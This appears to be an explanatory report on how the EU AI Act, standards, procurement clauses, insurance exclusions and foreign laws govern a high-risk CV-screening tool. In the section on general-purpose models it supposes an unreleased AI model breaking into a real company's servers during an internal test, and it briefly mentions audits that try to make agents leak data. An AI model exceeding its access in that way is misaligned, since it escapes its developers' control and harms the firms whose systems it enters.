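It makes sense to treat the two kinds of error differently. If a checker wrongly classifies a system as high-risk, the firm does some unnecessary work and will probably notice. If it wrongly clears the system, the checks end there. A firm can therefore act on an alarm straight away, but a person should confirm any clearance that would end the review. On present evidence, the work could be divided like this:

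| Task | Software's part | A person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing records with fixed limits, such as log retention or a missing signature | Decides | Updates the rule when the law changes |
| First risk classification | Proposes a class | Confirms any result below high-risk |
| Answering questions about the Act | Drafts an answer with citations | Reads the cited article in its current version |
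| Finding gaps in documentation | Reads everything first | Reviews the flags, and the most important controls in any case |
| Deciding whether data are representative enough or a residual risk is acceptable | Gathers the evidence | Makes the decision and signs it |

The last row is the least likely to change soon. Better models will make fewer mistakes about what the Act requires, but a benchmark can't mark as right or wrong a decision to accept that five applicants a year may unfairly lose an interview. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which offers an open dataset for testing such software, advises against using the software's output in place of legal advice.

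Because independent results are so scarce, firms considering a paid platform can run their own test. A firm could take 40 old assessment files, have a lawyer and an engineer agree on the faults in them, add a few new faults, and give the files to each vendor without the answers. At least half the files should be free of faults so that the test shows how many false alarms to expect. If a vendor refuses to take part, that is useful information too. With 40 files the results will be rough, but they will concern the firm's own documents.

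## What EU law requires before a system can be sold or used

From 2 December 2027, the seller of the CV tool must declare in its own name that the tool meets the AI Act, and is answerable if the declaration is wrong. Even an accurate compliance checker therefore can't clear the tool for sale. Article 16 lists what the seller must do first. The employer has far less to do, and sellers of AI systems outside the high-risk class don't have to take these steps.

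### Six steps to the first sale

Suppose the seller launches a completely new design in spring 2028, too late for the exemption for older designs. It would go through these steps:

1. Set up a quality management system. Article 17 requires written policies, procedures and instructions on 13 subjects, including design control, testing, data management, changes to the system and incident reports. One of the 13 is an accountability framework, which sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. The seller's release rule would belong in this system, along with the rule on who may override it.
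2. Build the tool to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and write the technical documentation that shows how it meets them. The seller must also state the tool's accuracy in the instructions, so the employer can compare that figure with its own trial.
3. Carry out the conformity assessment. For the CV tool this is "internal control", which Annex VI describes as three checks. The seller verifies that its quality system complies with Article 17, that the documentation shows a compliant tool, and that the way it designed the tool and plans to monitor it matches the documentation.
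4. Sign the EU declaration of conformity. By doing so, the seller takes responsibility for the tool's compliance. The declaration gives the signatory's name and job. Because the tool processes personal data, it must also state that the tool complies with data protection law, so the seller can't sign while its right to use old applications is still in doubt.
5. Affix the CE marking, the two letters familiar from toys and phone chargers. On software it can be digital, provided that users can easily find it, for example on the login screen.
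6. Register the firm and the tool in an EU database. For recruitment tools, the public can see the entry.

No authority reads the documentation or tests the tool before the first customer uses it, so the seller doesn't have to wait for approval after any of these steps. An authority can demand the documentation later, along with any logs the seller controls. If the seller has reason to think the tool doesn't comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool and, where applicable, inform its customers.

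A seller in Boston has the same duties if it puts the tool on the EU market. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, who checks that the declaration and documentation exist and keeps copies for ten years. A representative who has reason to think the seller is breaking the Act must resign and tell the authorities why. EU firms that import or distribute such a tool must check for the CE marking and the declaration, and must not pass the tool on if they have good reason to think it doesn't comply.

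### When an outside body has to assess the system

Self-assessment is the rule for most of the uses in Annex III. Article 43, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, sets out these routes:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometrics (point 1), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
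| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider applied only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the law on that product prescribes |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority does the assessment instead.

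The seller of the CV tool cannot choose a notified body, because Article 43 requires internal control for recruitment. The Act therefore doesn't provide for a consultant to "certify" the tool. A consultant may still find real faults, and customers may be glad of a second opinion, but the seller has to make the assessment and sign the declaration.

Delays to the standards affect the two groups differently. A firm that sells software for recognising faces in a crowd needs the standards to assess its own system, and without them it has to find a notified body and pay for the assessment. A firm that sells CV-screening software can assess its own system without them, and loses only the legal presumption of compliance that comes from following them.

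Internal control is a much weaker check than assessment by a notified body, partly because it has no rule on independence. A notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and its assessors may not help design or market high-risk AI systems or advise on them. Under internal control, the engineer who built the ranking at a firm of twelve people could also check the documentation. The Act's recitals defend self-assessment as suitable at least for an initial phase, on the grounds that professional certifiers have little experience with these risks. That argument was reasonable in 2024 but will become less convincing as notified bodies gain experience with biometrics and medical devices.

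### What EN 18286 asks of a firm

The seller now has one official guide to the first step, EN 18286:2026, a European standard for the quality management systems of firms that provide AI systems. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as meant mainly for providers of high-risk systems in any sector. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal, through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274, to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation five days later.

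The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a good idea of the contents, although the final text may differ. It follows a product from the first idea to monitoring after sale:

| Part of the draft | What the seller of the CV tool might do |
|---|---|
| Regulatory strategy and scope | List the legal duties for the tool and decide which products the system covers |
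| Management responsibility | Name the person who can refuse a release |
| Resources and competence | Show that whoever runs the age-bias test knows how to |
| Design, testing and data | Use the eight data steps and the release rule |
| Suppliers and changes | Require notice before the developer replaces the language model |
| Monitoring, incidents and faults | Set a deadline for investigating a drop in older applicants' pass rate |
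| Review | Check once a year whether all of this still works |

In an ordinary quality system, quality depends in large part on customer satisfaction. The draft instead equates quality with meeting all the duties the AI Act places on providers. Under the draft, a hiring tool that ranks older applicants unfairly would be a poor product, even if it saved recruiters two days a week and they were very satisfied with it.

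Some parts of the draft go beyond Article 17. It has a clause on environmental sustainability, which isn't among the article's 13 subjects, and an annex on consulting people whose fundamental rights the system could affect. The annex is guidance, so a firm could ignore it and still follow the standard. For the CV tool, consulting a few older job seekers would take only an afternoon and could turn up problems that the engineers hadn't thought of.

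The draft lets a provider take its size into account and build the requirements into a quality system it already has, so a small provider doesn't need a separate department for them. Article 17 also allows for size, but the system must still be rigorous enough to ensure that the product complies.

### What the presumption of conformity leaves out

Citation in the Official Journal doesn't make a standard mandatory. A firm may use its own method instead, but must explain in its quality system how that method achieves compliance. Digital Policy Alert could therefore mislead readers by listing EN 18286 as "in force" under requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything," but later calls it, more modestly, one of the first building blocks. The two standards bodies earn money when their members sell standards, which may help explain the stronger claim.

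Citation brings a presumption of conformity, limited to the requirements that the standard covers. An authority inspecting a seller that has followed EN 18286 should assume that the quality system is adequate unless it finds evidence otherwise. The presumption doesn't extend to the tool, which can fail a test for age bias even when the seller has an excellent testing procedure and follows it exactly.

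It's debatable whether the presumption even covers the quality system. Article 40(1) grants it for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's 2025 request for the standards also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. However, the July 2026 amendment to Article 40(2) refers to standards that support a presumption of conformity with both Sections 2 and 3, and Osborne Clarke says it isn't clear how much of the old paragraph the new wording replaces. A court would probably accept the wider reading, because otherwise citing a quality management standard would achieve very little. Until a court does, the seller should treat EN 18286 as strong evidence and keep its own explanation of how its system meets Article 17.

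A certificate for another standard won't give the presumption of conformity. The Commission examined the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall aim are different. Much of the work done for ISO/IEC 42001 will still carry over, and the draft of EN 18286 includes a table matching the two standards.

The companion standards, which would specify how good the seller's tool has to be, are unfinished. They cover subjects including risk management, datasets, bias, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. If standards are late or inadequate, the Act allows the Commission to write substitutes, called common specifications, which would also give a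 presumption of conformity. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write them but might issue guidance instead. Guidance would be quicker but would not give the seller a presumption of conformity.

Article 42 creates a presumption of compliance that doesn't depend on any standard. A system trained and tested on data that reflect the setting where it will be used is presumed to meet Article 10(4), the rule on matching data to the setting. A seller entering Poland can therefore gain this presumption by training and testing the tool on Polish applications. It would still have to show separately that the data are representative and that it has looked for bias.

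### The Ombudsman's inquiry into who writes the standards

Because the Act uses terms like "sufficiently representative" without giving figures, the people who draft the standards have a lot of influence over what the law demands in practice. They work in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that big technology companies dominate the drafting, and that the Commission had failed to make the committee reveal its members' interests or publish its minutes. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September.

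The Commission replied that it had no official figures on how many members came from industry. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed an expert, but not who employs that expert. The Commission pointed to a committee questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Some of that majority may still work for industry, because an "independent" may be a consultant whose main client is a technology company. For this reason, Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for consultants to disclose their clients.

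The Commission reasonably argued that writing standards requires people who know how companies build these systems, and that companies are the standards' main users. The convenor of the working group on the quality management standard comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. Consumer groups and trade unions also take part, with EU funding. Seven Commission officials observe the committee but do not draft the standards, and the Commission decides whether to cite each finished standard.

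The dispute over secrecy was about when a standard becomes law. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling doesn't apply to drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect. By the Commission's own argument, EN 18286 became part of EU law when it was cited in the Official Journal, so the seller should be able to obtain the text from the Commission on request, but the minutes that would explain its wording remain private.

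European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho accepted in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Commission had clarified its monitoring. She added that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. Anjinho said that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to push those bodies towards more openness and made several suggestions.

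The outcome seems a fair judgement on the Commission, but it doesn't settle whether industry dominates. Outsiders can't check that claim, or the Commission's answer to it, without a public list of members and their employers, which would take very little work to publish.

### What the employer owes, and when it becomes the provider

The employer doesn't need a quality management system, technical documentation, a declaration of conformity or CE marking. Article 26 covers how the employer uses the tool, and leaves the employer free to organise its own staff and resources. It therefore doesn't set how many hours a week someone must spend reading low-ranked CVs. A bank or other financial firm can meet the duty to monitor the system by following the internal governance rules that already apply to it under financial services law.

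Article 26 doesn't require a private employer to check that the tool has a CE marking. A public authority, such as a town council, may not use a high-risk system if it finds that the provider hasn't registered it. A private employer would be careless not to check the registration too, since it takes only a few minutes.

The employer takes on all the provider's duties if it does one of three things listed in Article 25. The last row of the table shows a case that the article may not cover:

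| What the employer does | Does it become the provider? |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on the tool | Yes, although a contract may leave the provider's tasks with the seller |
| Makes a substantial modification, for example by retraining the tool on its own past hires so that error rates change | Yes |
| Uses a general chatbot to rank applicants | Yes, because a system that was not high-risk has become high-risk |
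| Uses a tool for graduate jobs on warehouse applicants, without altering it | Perhaps not, because the tool was already high-risk and the employer hasn't changed it |

In the warehouse case, the employer would still be breaking its duty to follow the instructions, but it wouldn't have to produce technical documentation for a tool that somebody else built.

When an employer becomes the provider, the original seller stops being the provider of that particular system. The seller must then help the employer, including by listing the tool's known limitations and the ways it can fail and by giving access for testing, though it can protect its trade secrets. A seller that had clearly ruled out high-risk use owes none of this help, so the employer would have to document training data it has never seen. Article 25 will probably work mostly as a deterrent, with lawyers telling employers to leave bought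 systems as they are.

### Simpler terms for small firms and older designs

The Act makes concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff and either annual turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The July 2026 amendment extended several of these concessions to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Firms in both groups may use the simplified form for technical documentation and scale their quality systems to their size, but neither group is exempt from the six steps.

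Small firms also face lower maximum fines. For breaches of the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, the Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A seller with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, and an employer with a turnover of €4 billion up to €120 million. An order to take the tool off the market is a greater threat to the small seller than the fine, because the tool may be its only product.

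The Act applies to high-risk systems even if they are free and open-source. It excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act may therefore apply to an employer that pilots an unfinished tool on real job applicants.

The biggest concession is for older designs, which the high-risk rules don't cover until they change significantly. The Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The seller of a new tool can plan for retraining in the conformity assessment, but an older tool has no such assessment, so retraining that affects whether it would meet the requirements could end the exemption. A seller that wants to keep the exemption may stop improving the tool, which would be bad for applicants.

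In 2028, a CV tool without a CE marking could therefore be either exempt or illegal, and an employer buying it could not tell which from the missing marking alone. The employer should ask when the seller first put that design on the market and what has changed since, and write the answers into the contract.

### General-purpose models and the Commission's powers

Developers of general-purpose models must publish the training summary, inform the firms that build on their models, keep technical documentation and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attacks. The Act doesn't require developers to carry out a conformity assessment, affix a CE marking or get an authority's approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale.

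The Commission enforces these duties itself, and its main powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for refusing to hand over documents, withholding access to a model or ignoring a request to restrict it.

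By early December 2026, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents involving their models but had not announced formal proceedings or a fine. In a case about such an incident, a developer might argue that the Act's exclusion for research and testing covers a break-in by an unreleased model during an internal test. The Commission could answer that a model which enters a real company's servers is no longer in a laboratory, or that the developer had already put the model on sale. Nobody has tested either argument in court.

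Such cases affect the seller of the CV tool even though it can't be a party to them. If the Commission restricted the language model the tool uses, the seller would have to switch models, repeat its tests for age bias and misread CVs, and perhaps carry out a new conformity assessment. Its contract with the model's developer should specify who pays for this.

### How close this comes to a licence to sell

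One argument for seeing the Act as making governance a condition of sale is that the six steps are hard to fake. A firm can't describe where its data came from if nobody recorded it, or produce a signed and dated report of a test that nobody ran. The accountability framework makes it a legal requirement to set out who answers for which decision, which used to be an internal matter. An authority can act without proving that anyone suffered harm. If the CE marking, the declaration or the registration is missing, it can order the seller to put that right, and restrict or ban sales if the seller doesn't. Importers and distributors must also check for the marking, and the developer of the language model must agree in writing to supply what the seller needs.

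The opposite view is that the Act applies to few firms, takes effect late, and relies mostly on firms assessing themselves. At appliedAI's rate of 18%, an employer with 50 AI systems in January 2028 would have nine that are clearly high-risk, not counting the many that are hard to classify. If the employer bought eight of the nine before the deadline and nobody has redesigned them, only one would have a CE marking. The seller would have assessed that system itself, using its own view of acceptable risk and possibly without finished standards.

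The second view will probably be more accurate for the first year or two. The first view will become more accurate as sellers replace old designs, and it is already the right one for a firm planning a new recruitment tool for 2028. "Licence" is still a misleading word, because a licence usually comes from somebody who could have refused it. The declaration of conformity is more like a tax return. The firm fills it in, the authority accepts it provisionally, and the firm can be fined if a later check finds a false entry.

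Tax authorities catch many false returns because employers and banks send them separate figures. For the CV tool, independent information would have to come from employers' incident reports and applicants' complaints, and a rejected applicant usually cannot know how the tool ranked other people. Authorities could partly make up for this lack of information by picking recruitment tools at random from the EU database and requesting their technical documentation. Even a few dozen requests a year would give other sellers a reason to keep their documentation in order.

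## What customers, insurers and other governments require

An employer can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen the seller's technical documentation, without waiting for an authority to ask for it. It can do this now, a year before the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply.

### Model clauses for public buyers

Large buyers usually start with a questionnaire about the supplier's data, tests, security and subcontractors. The answers help them choose a supplier, but one that wrote "yes, we test for bias" may not be liable if it later stops testing, unless the contract makes that answer binding. Buyers therefore add clauses on documents, audits and who pays if somebody sues.

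The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are templates for public bodies. Inside Privacy notes that they are not binding, and the Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position. A town council can attach them to its contract for the CV tool, change them or ignore them.

Much of the text repeats the Act's duties for providers, including the eight matters that a provider's data practices must cover. In several places it gives the buyer more than the Act does:

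| Subject | AI Act | Model clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The seller keeps it for the authorities | The seller hands it to the buyer on delivery |
| Logs the seller controls | At least six months | The whole contract, after which the buyer gets them |
| Inspection | By the authorities | The buyer may audit once a year or after a substantial modification, with access to staff and premises |
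| Claims by outsiders | Left to other law | The seller covers claims over intellectual property, data protection or "equivalent rights" |
| Start | 2 December 2027 | As soon as the contract requires it |

The council pays for any outside auditor and gives the seller a reasonable fee for the work an audit involves, but the seller loses the fee if the audit finds a breach. The council may also publish the audit's conclusions, which a small firm with one product would probably fear more than losing the fee.

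The clauses have three weaknesses. An annex leaves the required level of accuracy blank, so a buyer who forgets to fill it in has no figure to enforce. The seller still judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. The promise to cover third parties' claims doesn't mention discrimination, the most likely claim against a CV tool, and lawyers could dispute whether discrimination infringes an "equivalent" right. An employer that borrows the text should name discrimination explicitly.

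Nobody seems to have counted how many tenders use the clauses. In the opinion of an IAPP contributor, who gives no figures, they are rapidly becoming a source of best practice for private contracts too. There is a lighter set for AI that isn't high-risk. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, a critique of the earlier drafts, Sanchez-Graells expected most public purchases to fall under the lighter set. He also worried that suppliers who classify their own systems would choose the lower risk class to get the easier contract. That is less of a danger for the CV tool, since ranking applicants is plainly high-risk.

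### What the employer asks before it signs

A private employer can pick the parts it needs. For the CV tool, this would be a reasonable list:

| Question | Evidence worth having | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did you test for age bias? | A dated report with pass rates by job and age group | A new report before each new version |
| Where did your training applications come from? | A list of sources and the terms of each | The seller pays if a source's owner sues |
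| What will you do with our applicants' data? | A map of where the data go, including subcontractors | No training on them without written permission |
| What has gone wrong so far? | Faults and complaints from the past two years | The employer hears of new ones within two days |
| Can we check all this? | The name of a customer who has done so | A yearly audit |
| Who pays if an applicant sues us? | The seller's insurance policy, with its exclusions | The seller keeps that cover and reports any change |

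The fourth question is the most revealing, because a seller that has run a CV tool for three years and reports no faults has either been very lucky or isn't looking for them.

Buyers don't always make evidence of governance a condition of winning a contract. Suppose a tender awards 100 points, 60 of them for price and 5 for a governance certificate. A seller without the certificate can still win by offering a slightly lower price. If the tender rejects any bid without the certificate, that seller can't win. Surveys of how many buyers "ask for" evidence of governance usually mix these two cases, and companies rarely publish their tenders, so there is no good figure for how often sellers lose deals for lack of governance.

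A customer can also impose terms only on the firm it buys from, not on that firm's suppliers. A firm of twelve people that buys a language model on standard terms can't let the customer's auditors into the developer's offices, or promise facts about training data that the developer won't disclose. It should check what its own supplier owes it before agreeing to any terms about the model, because a salesperson eager to close a deal may accept terms the firm can't meet.

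Questionnaires are expensive to answer. If 40 prospective customers a year each send 150 questions, and each answer takes ten minutes, the seller spends 1,000 hours a year answering them, more than half of one employee's working time. One certificate that every customer accepted would be much cheaper.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

The obvious standard to require is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 for AI management systems. To get a certificate, a firm has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and suppliers. The firm may leave some out if it justifies each omission in a statement of applicability.

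An outside certification body then audits the firm in two stages. In the first, auditors read the policies and decide whether the firm is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to check that the policies are followed. At the CV seller, they might pick three releases and ask for the risk assessment and approval of each. The firm has to fix any serious gap they find before it gets the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

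A certificate may cover only some of a seller's products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that it had obtained one for four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. It passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Customers of other AWS services could not rely on that certificate. An employer buying a CV tool should therefore ask the seller for the certificate, its scope and the statement of applicability, and check that the scope includes the tool.

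Even then, the auditors have examined how the seller runs its affairs, not how the tool ranks people. If the seller decided that a ratio of 0.70 was acceptable, the auditors would check only whether it had followed its own procedure for deciding. The certificate therefore can't establish that the tool conforms with the AI Act, which sets requirements for the product itself. It also can't replace EN 18286 on the seller's quality management system.

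Auditors vary, and the firms they audit pay them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). By then, firms had been able to get certificates for a year and a half, and some, including AWS, had done so. A buyer can reasonably ask whether a national accreditation body has checked the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006.

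There is no reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's survey for 2024 covered 16 management standards but not this one. It counted 1,474,118 certificates for quality management and 96,709 for information security. Claims that ISO/IEC 42001 is becoming the norm rest mostly on announcements by firms that hold or sell certificates.

It is just as hard to say who demands the standard, because nobody has published a systematic study of tenders. The large buyer that consultants tend to cite is Microsoft, which refers to the standard in its requirements for suppliers of AI systems. The sensible course for the CV seller is to ask its ten biggest prospects whether they would require a certificate, give a few extra points for it or merely welcome it, and to pay for one only if enough of them would require it.

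### AI exclusions in liability policies

The seller's contractual promise to pay the employer's losses protects the employer only if the seller has the money. A seller with a turnover of €2 million couldn't pay a €10 million judgment. The employer will want the promise to be insured, but some insurers are withdrawing such cover.

In January 2026, Verisk, a US company that drafts standard policy wordings for insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. This insurance covers a firm that injures people, damages property, or commits certain other wrongs such as defamation. The broadest exclusion removes all of that cover for harm arising out of generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition includes any trained system able to create "content or responses". The CV tool outputs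 only a ranked list, but it runs on a language model, so an insurer would have a good argument that the exclusion applies.

This matters less for recruitment than the headlines suggest, because general liability insurance wouldn't normally cover a rejected applicant's claim. In *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, the insurer Chubb puts discriminatory hiring by an AI model mainly under employment practices insurance, which covers employers against claims by staff and applicants. The directors' policy and the software supplier's errors and omissions policy may also apply. Errors and omissions insurance covers customers' losses from faulty professional work, so it's the policy the CV seller most needs.

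The US insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions, directors' and fiduciary policies. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, reproduces a wording that opens with the same terms. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. This includes claims over "inadequate or deficient policies, practices, procedures, or training relating to Artificial Intelligence", and any demand that the company assess or monitor its AI risks. Under this wording, a seller with immaculate governance records has no more cover for these claims than a seller with no records.

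Other wordings are nearly as broad. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes an actual policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. If the seller's staff had used a chatbot to draft a disputed contract, the insurer might try to refuse a claim unrelated to ranking. Haynes Boone, which represents policyholders, points out that such terms may be negotiable.

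The number of policies that now contain an exclusion is unknown. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells the cover that would fill the gap. In July 2026, six months after the exclusions became available, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that insurers were increasingly filing with state regulators to use them. A Verisk vice president who helped write them did not know how many insurers had adopted them. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described AI exclusions as spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are expressly writing AI cover into their policies, while US insurers remain focused on exclusions.

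An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it because nothing excludes it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The employer should read the wording of the seller's policy at every renewal, because the new policy may no longer cover AI.

### Cover that depends on evidence

Insurers that do offer cover want to know what they are insuring, and Hopkins suggests questions for their application forms: who checks the AI's output and with what qualifications, what training users get, whether clients consented to the use of their confidential data, and how contracts divide the risk. These are a lawyer's suggestions, and no insurer has to use them.

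Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* warns that a wrong answer can lead to rescission, which means that the insurer treats the policy as if it had never existed. A firm that describes an informal internal practice on the form may therefore have to prove that the description is true. Suppose the employer writes that a trained recruiter reviews 60 low-ranked CVs every week. If the logs later show that she opened all 60 within four minutes, the insurer has a reason to contest the claim.

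Chubb tells buyers to document AI governance and ownership before they renew their policies, and to treat the documents as an asset for their defence. It is less certain that this also gets them a better price. Chubb's guide lists "what board-level governance evidence will improve terms?" as a question to ask an insurer, but doesn't answer it.

A US start-up called AIUC links insurance for AI agents to a standard it publishes, AIUC-1, under which auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously. Fortune (2025) reported that the price of the insurance reflects how safe the system proves to be. LRQA, a testing company that has partnered with AIUC, says that certified firms undergo thousands of simulated attacks every quarter, and that certification "unlocked" an insurance policy for ElevenLabs' voice agents.

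For ElevenLabs, passing an audit seems to have been a condition of cover. Zeltser objects that AIUC writes the standard, performs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took money from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if they certified bad agents. That is a fair answer only if AIUC keeps a large share of the risk itself, rather than other insurers carrying most of it.

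AI insurance doesn't always require an audit. Testudo promised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", but it initially planned to turn away firms that customise a model for a particular application, as the CV seller does. The seller might try Armilla, which arranges AI liability cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's, with limits of up to $25 million per company. Armilla says that Fortune 1000 companies now require AI insurance as a standard condition of procurement, but it gives no count and would benefit commercially from such a requirement.

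### Whether other countries require governance first

Outside the EU, lawmakers disagree about whether a firm has to show any of this before it launches a system. The position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Law | Must the firm show governance before deployment? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI services | Yes, to the regulator, if the service is public and could sway opinion | In force since August 2023 |
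| South Korea, AI Basic Act | It must have safeguards for high-impact systems, but needs no approval | In force since January 2026, with fines on hold for at least a year |
| New York City, hiring tools | Yes, by publishing an independent bias audit | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado, automated decisions | No | Applies from January 2027 |
| Texas, AI governance act | No, but governance can help in court | In force since January 2026 |

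China comes closest to requiring a licence. A firm that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, which in practice can delay the launch. The regulator had listed 302 filed services by the end of 2024, and the number has grown since. A technical document from February 2024 sets numerical pass marks, which the EU's Act lacks. Staff must examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They must also check the service's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must pass.

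A good part of what those rigorous-looking numbers measure is political. The list of unacceptable content includes discrimination, but also anything that undermines state power or "core socialist values". China's example shows that a government can require evidence from hundreds of services before launch, but it doesn't show that the evidence protects users. The rules exempt firms that don't offer the service to the public, so a tool that only an employer's recruiters use would probably be exempt.

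South Korea's law is closer to the EU's. It classes recruitment as "high-impact", and a firm must work out in advance whether its system falls into that class. If it does, the firm needs a risk management plan, a way to explain results, human oversight and documents to prove all three, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. The maximum fine is 30 million won (under €20,000), and the government said it would hold off fining anyone for at least the first year. The law only calls on firms to try to assess the effects on people's rights, but it directs public bodies to favour products that have had such an assessment, so having one may help a firm sell to the state.

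New York City has the rule that applies most directly to the CV tool. An employer there may not use a tool that substantially assists hiring decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. It needn't cover age, so the CV tool could show no bias in an audit even though it passes 21% of over-50s and 30% of everybody else.

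Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect and replaced it with a less demanding law. The original would have required firms that used high-risk systems to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. Firms that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 could have used that in their defence. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new law drops the impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining requirements as notice, record-keeping and human review.

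Under Colorado's replacement law, people who get an adverse decision will be able to correct wrong data about themselves and, in some cases, have a human reconsider. The privacy group EPIC objects that many industries likely to use AI for such decisions are exempt, and that individuals can't sue because only the attorney general can enforce the law. The attorney general must also write detailed rules before 1 January. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, told reporters that the original had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was maybe "a little bit ahead" of his time (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). A seller that built its governance programme around the 2024 Act can still use the records, but no longer has a Colorado deadline to justify the expense.

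Texas's AI law bans a short list of practices, such as developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and requires no assessment before launch. But a firm sued by the attorney general can escape liability if it discovered the violation itself, for example through testing. Discovery through an internal review process also counts, provided that the firm substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Adopting a framework without finding the violation is not enough, although commentators often describe the law as protecting any firm that follows NIST.

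The defence is worth having because a violation that a firm can't cure may cost $80,000 to $200,000. But few sellers of CV-screening tools will need it. The law expressly requires more than unequal results to prove intent, so a tool that marks down older applicants by accident wouldn't violate it, though federal employment law would still apply.

### Bank model-risk rules

Banks are the clearest case of governance as a precondition for deployment, but only for one narrow group of models. An EU bank needs its supervisor's permission before it uses its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold. US supervisors have become less strict about most other models.

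The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026, keeps effective challenge, the model inventory and validation, which should generally happen before a model is first used. If the business need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validating it, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the vendor won't show the code or data. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, but supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices.

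The April guidance would do little to protect job applicants. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a bank could argue that a CV tool built on a language model is generative AI, which the guidance doesn't cover.

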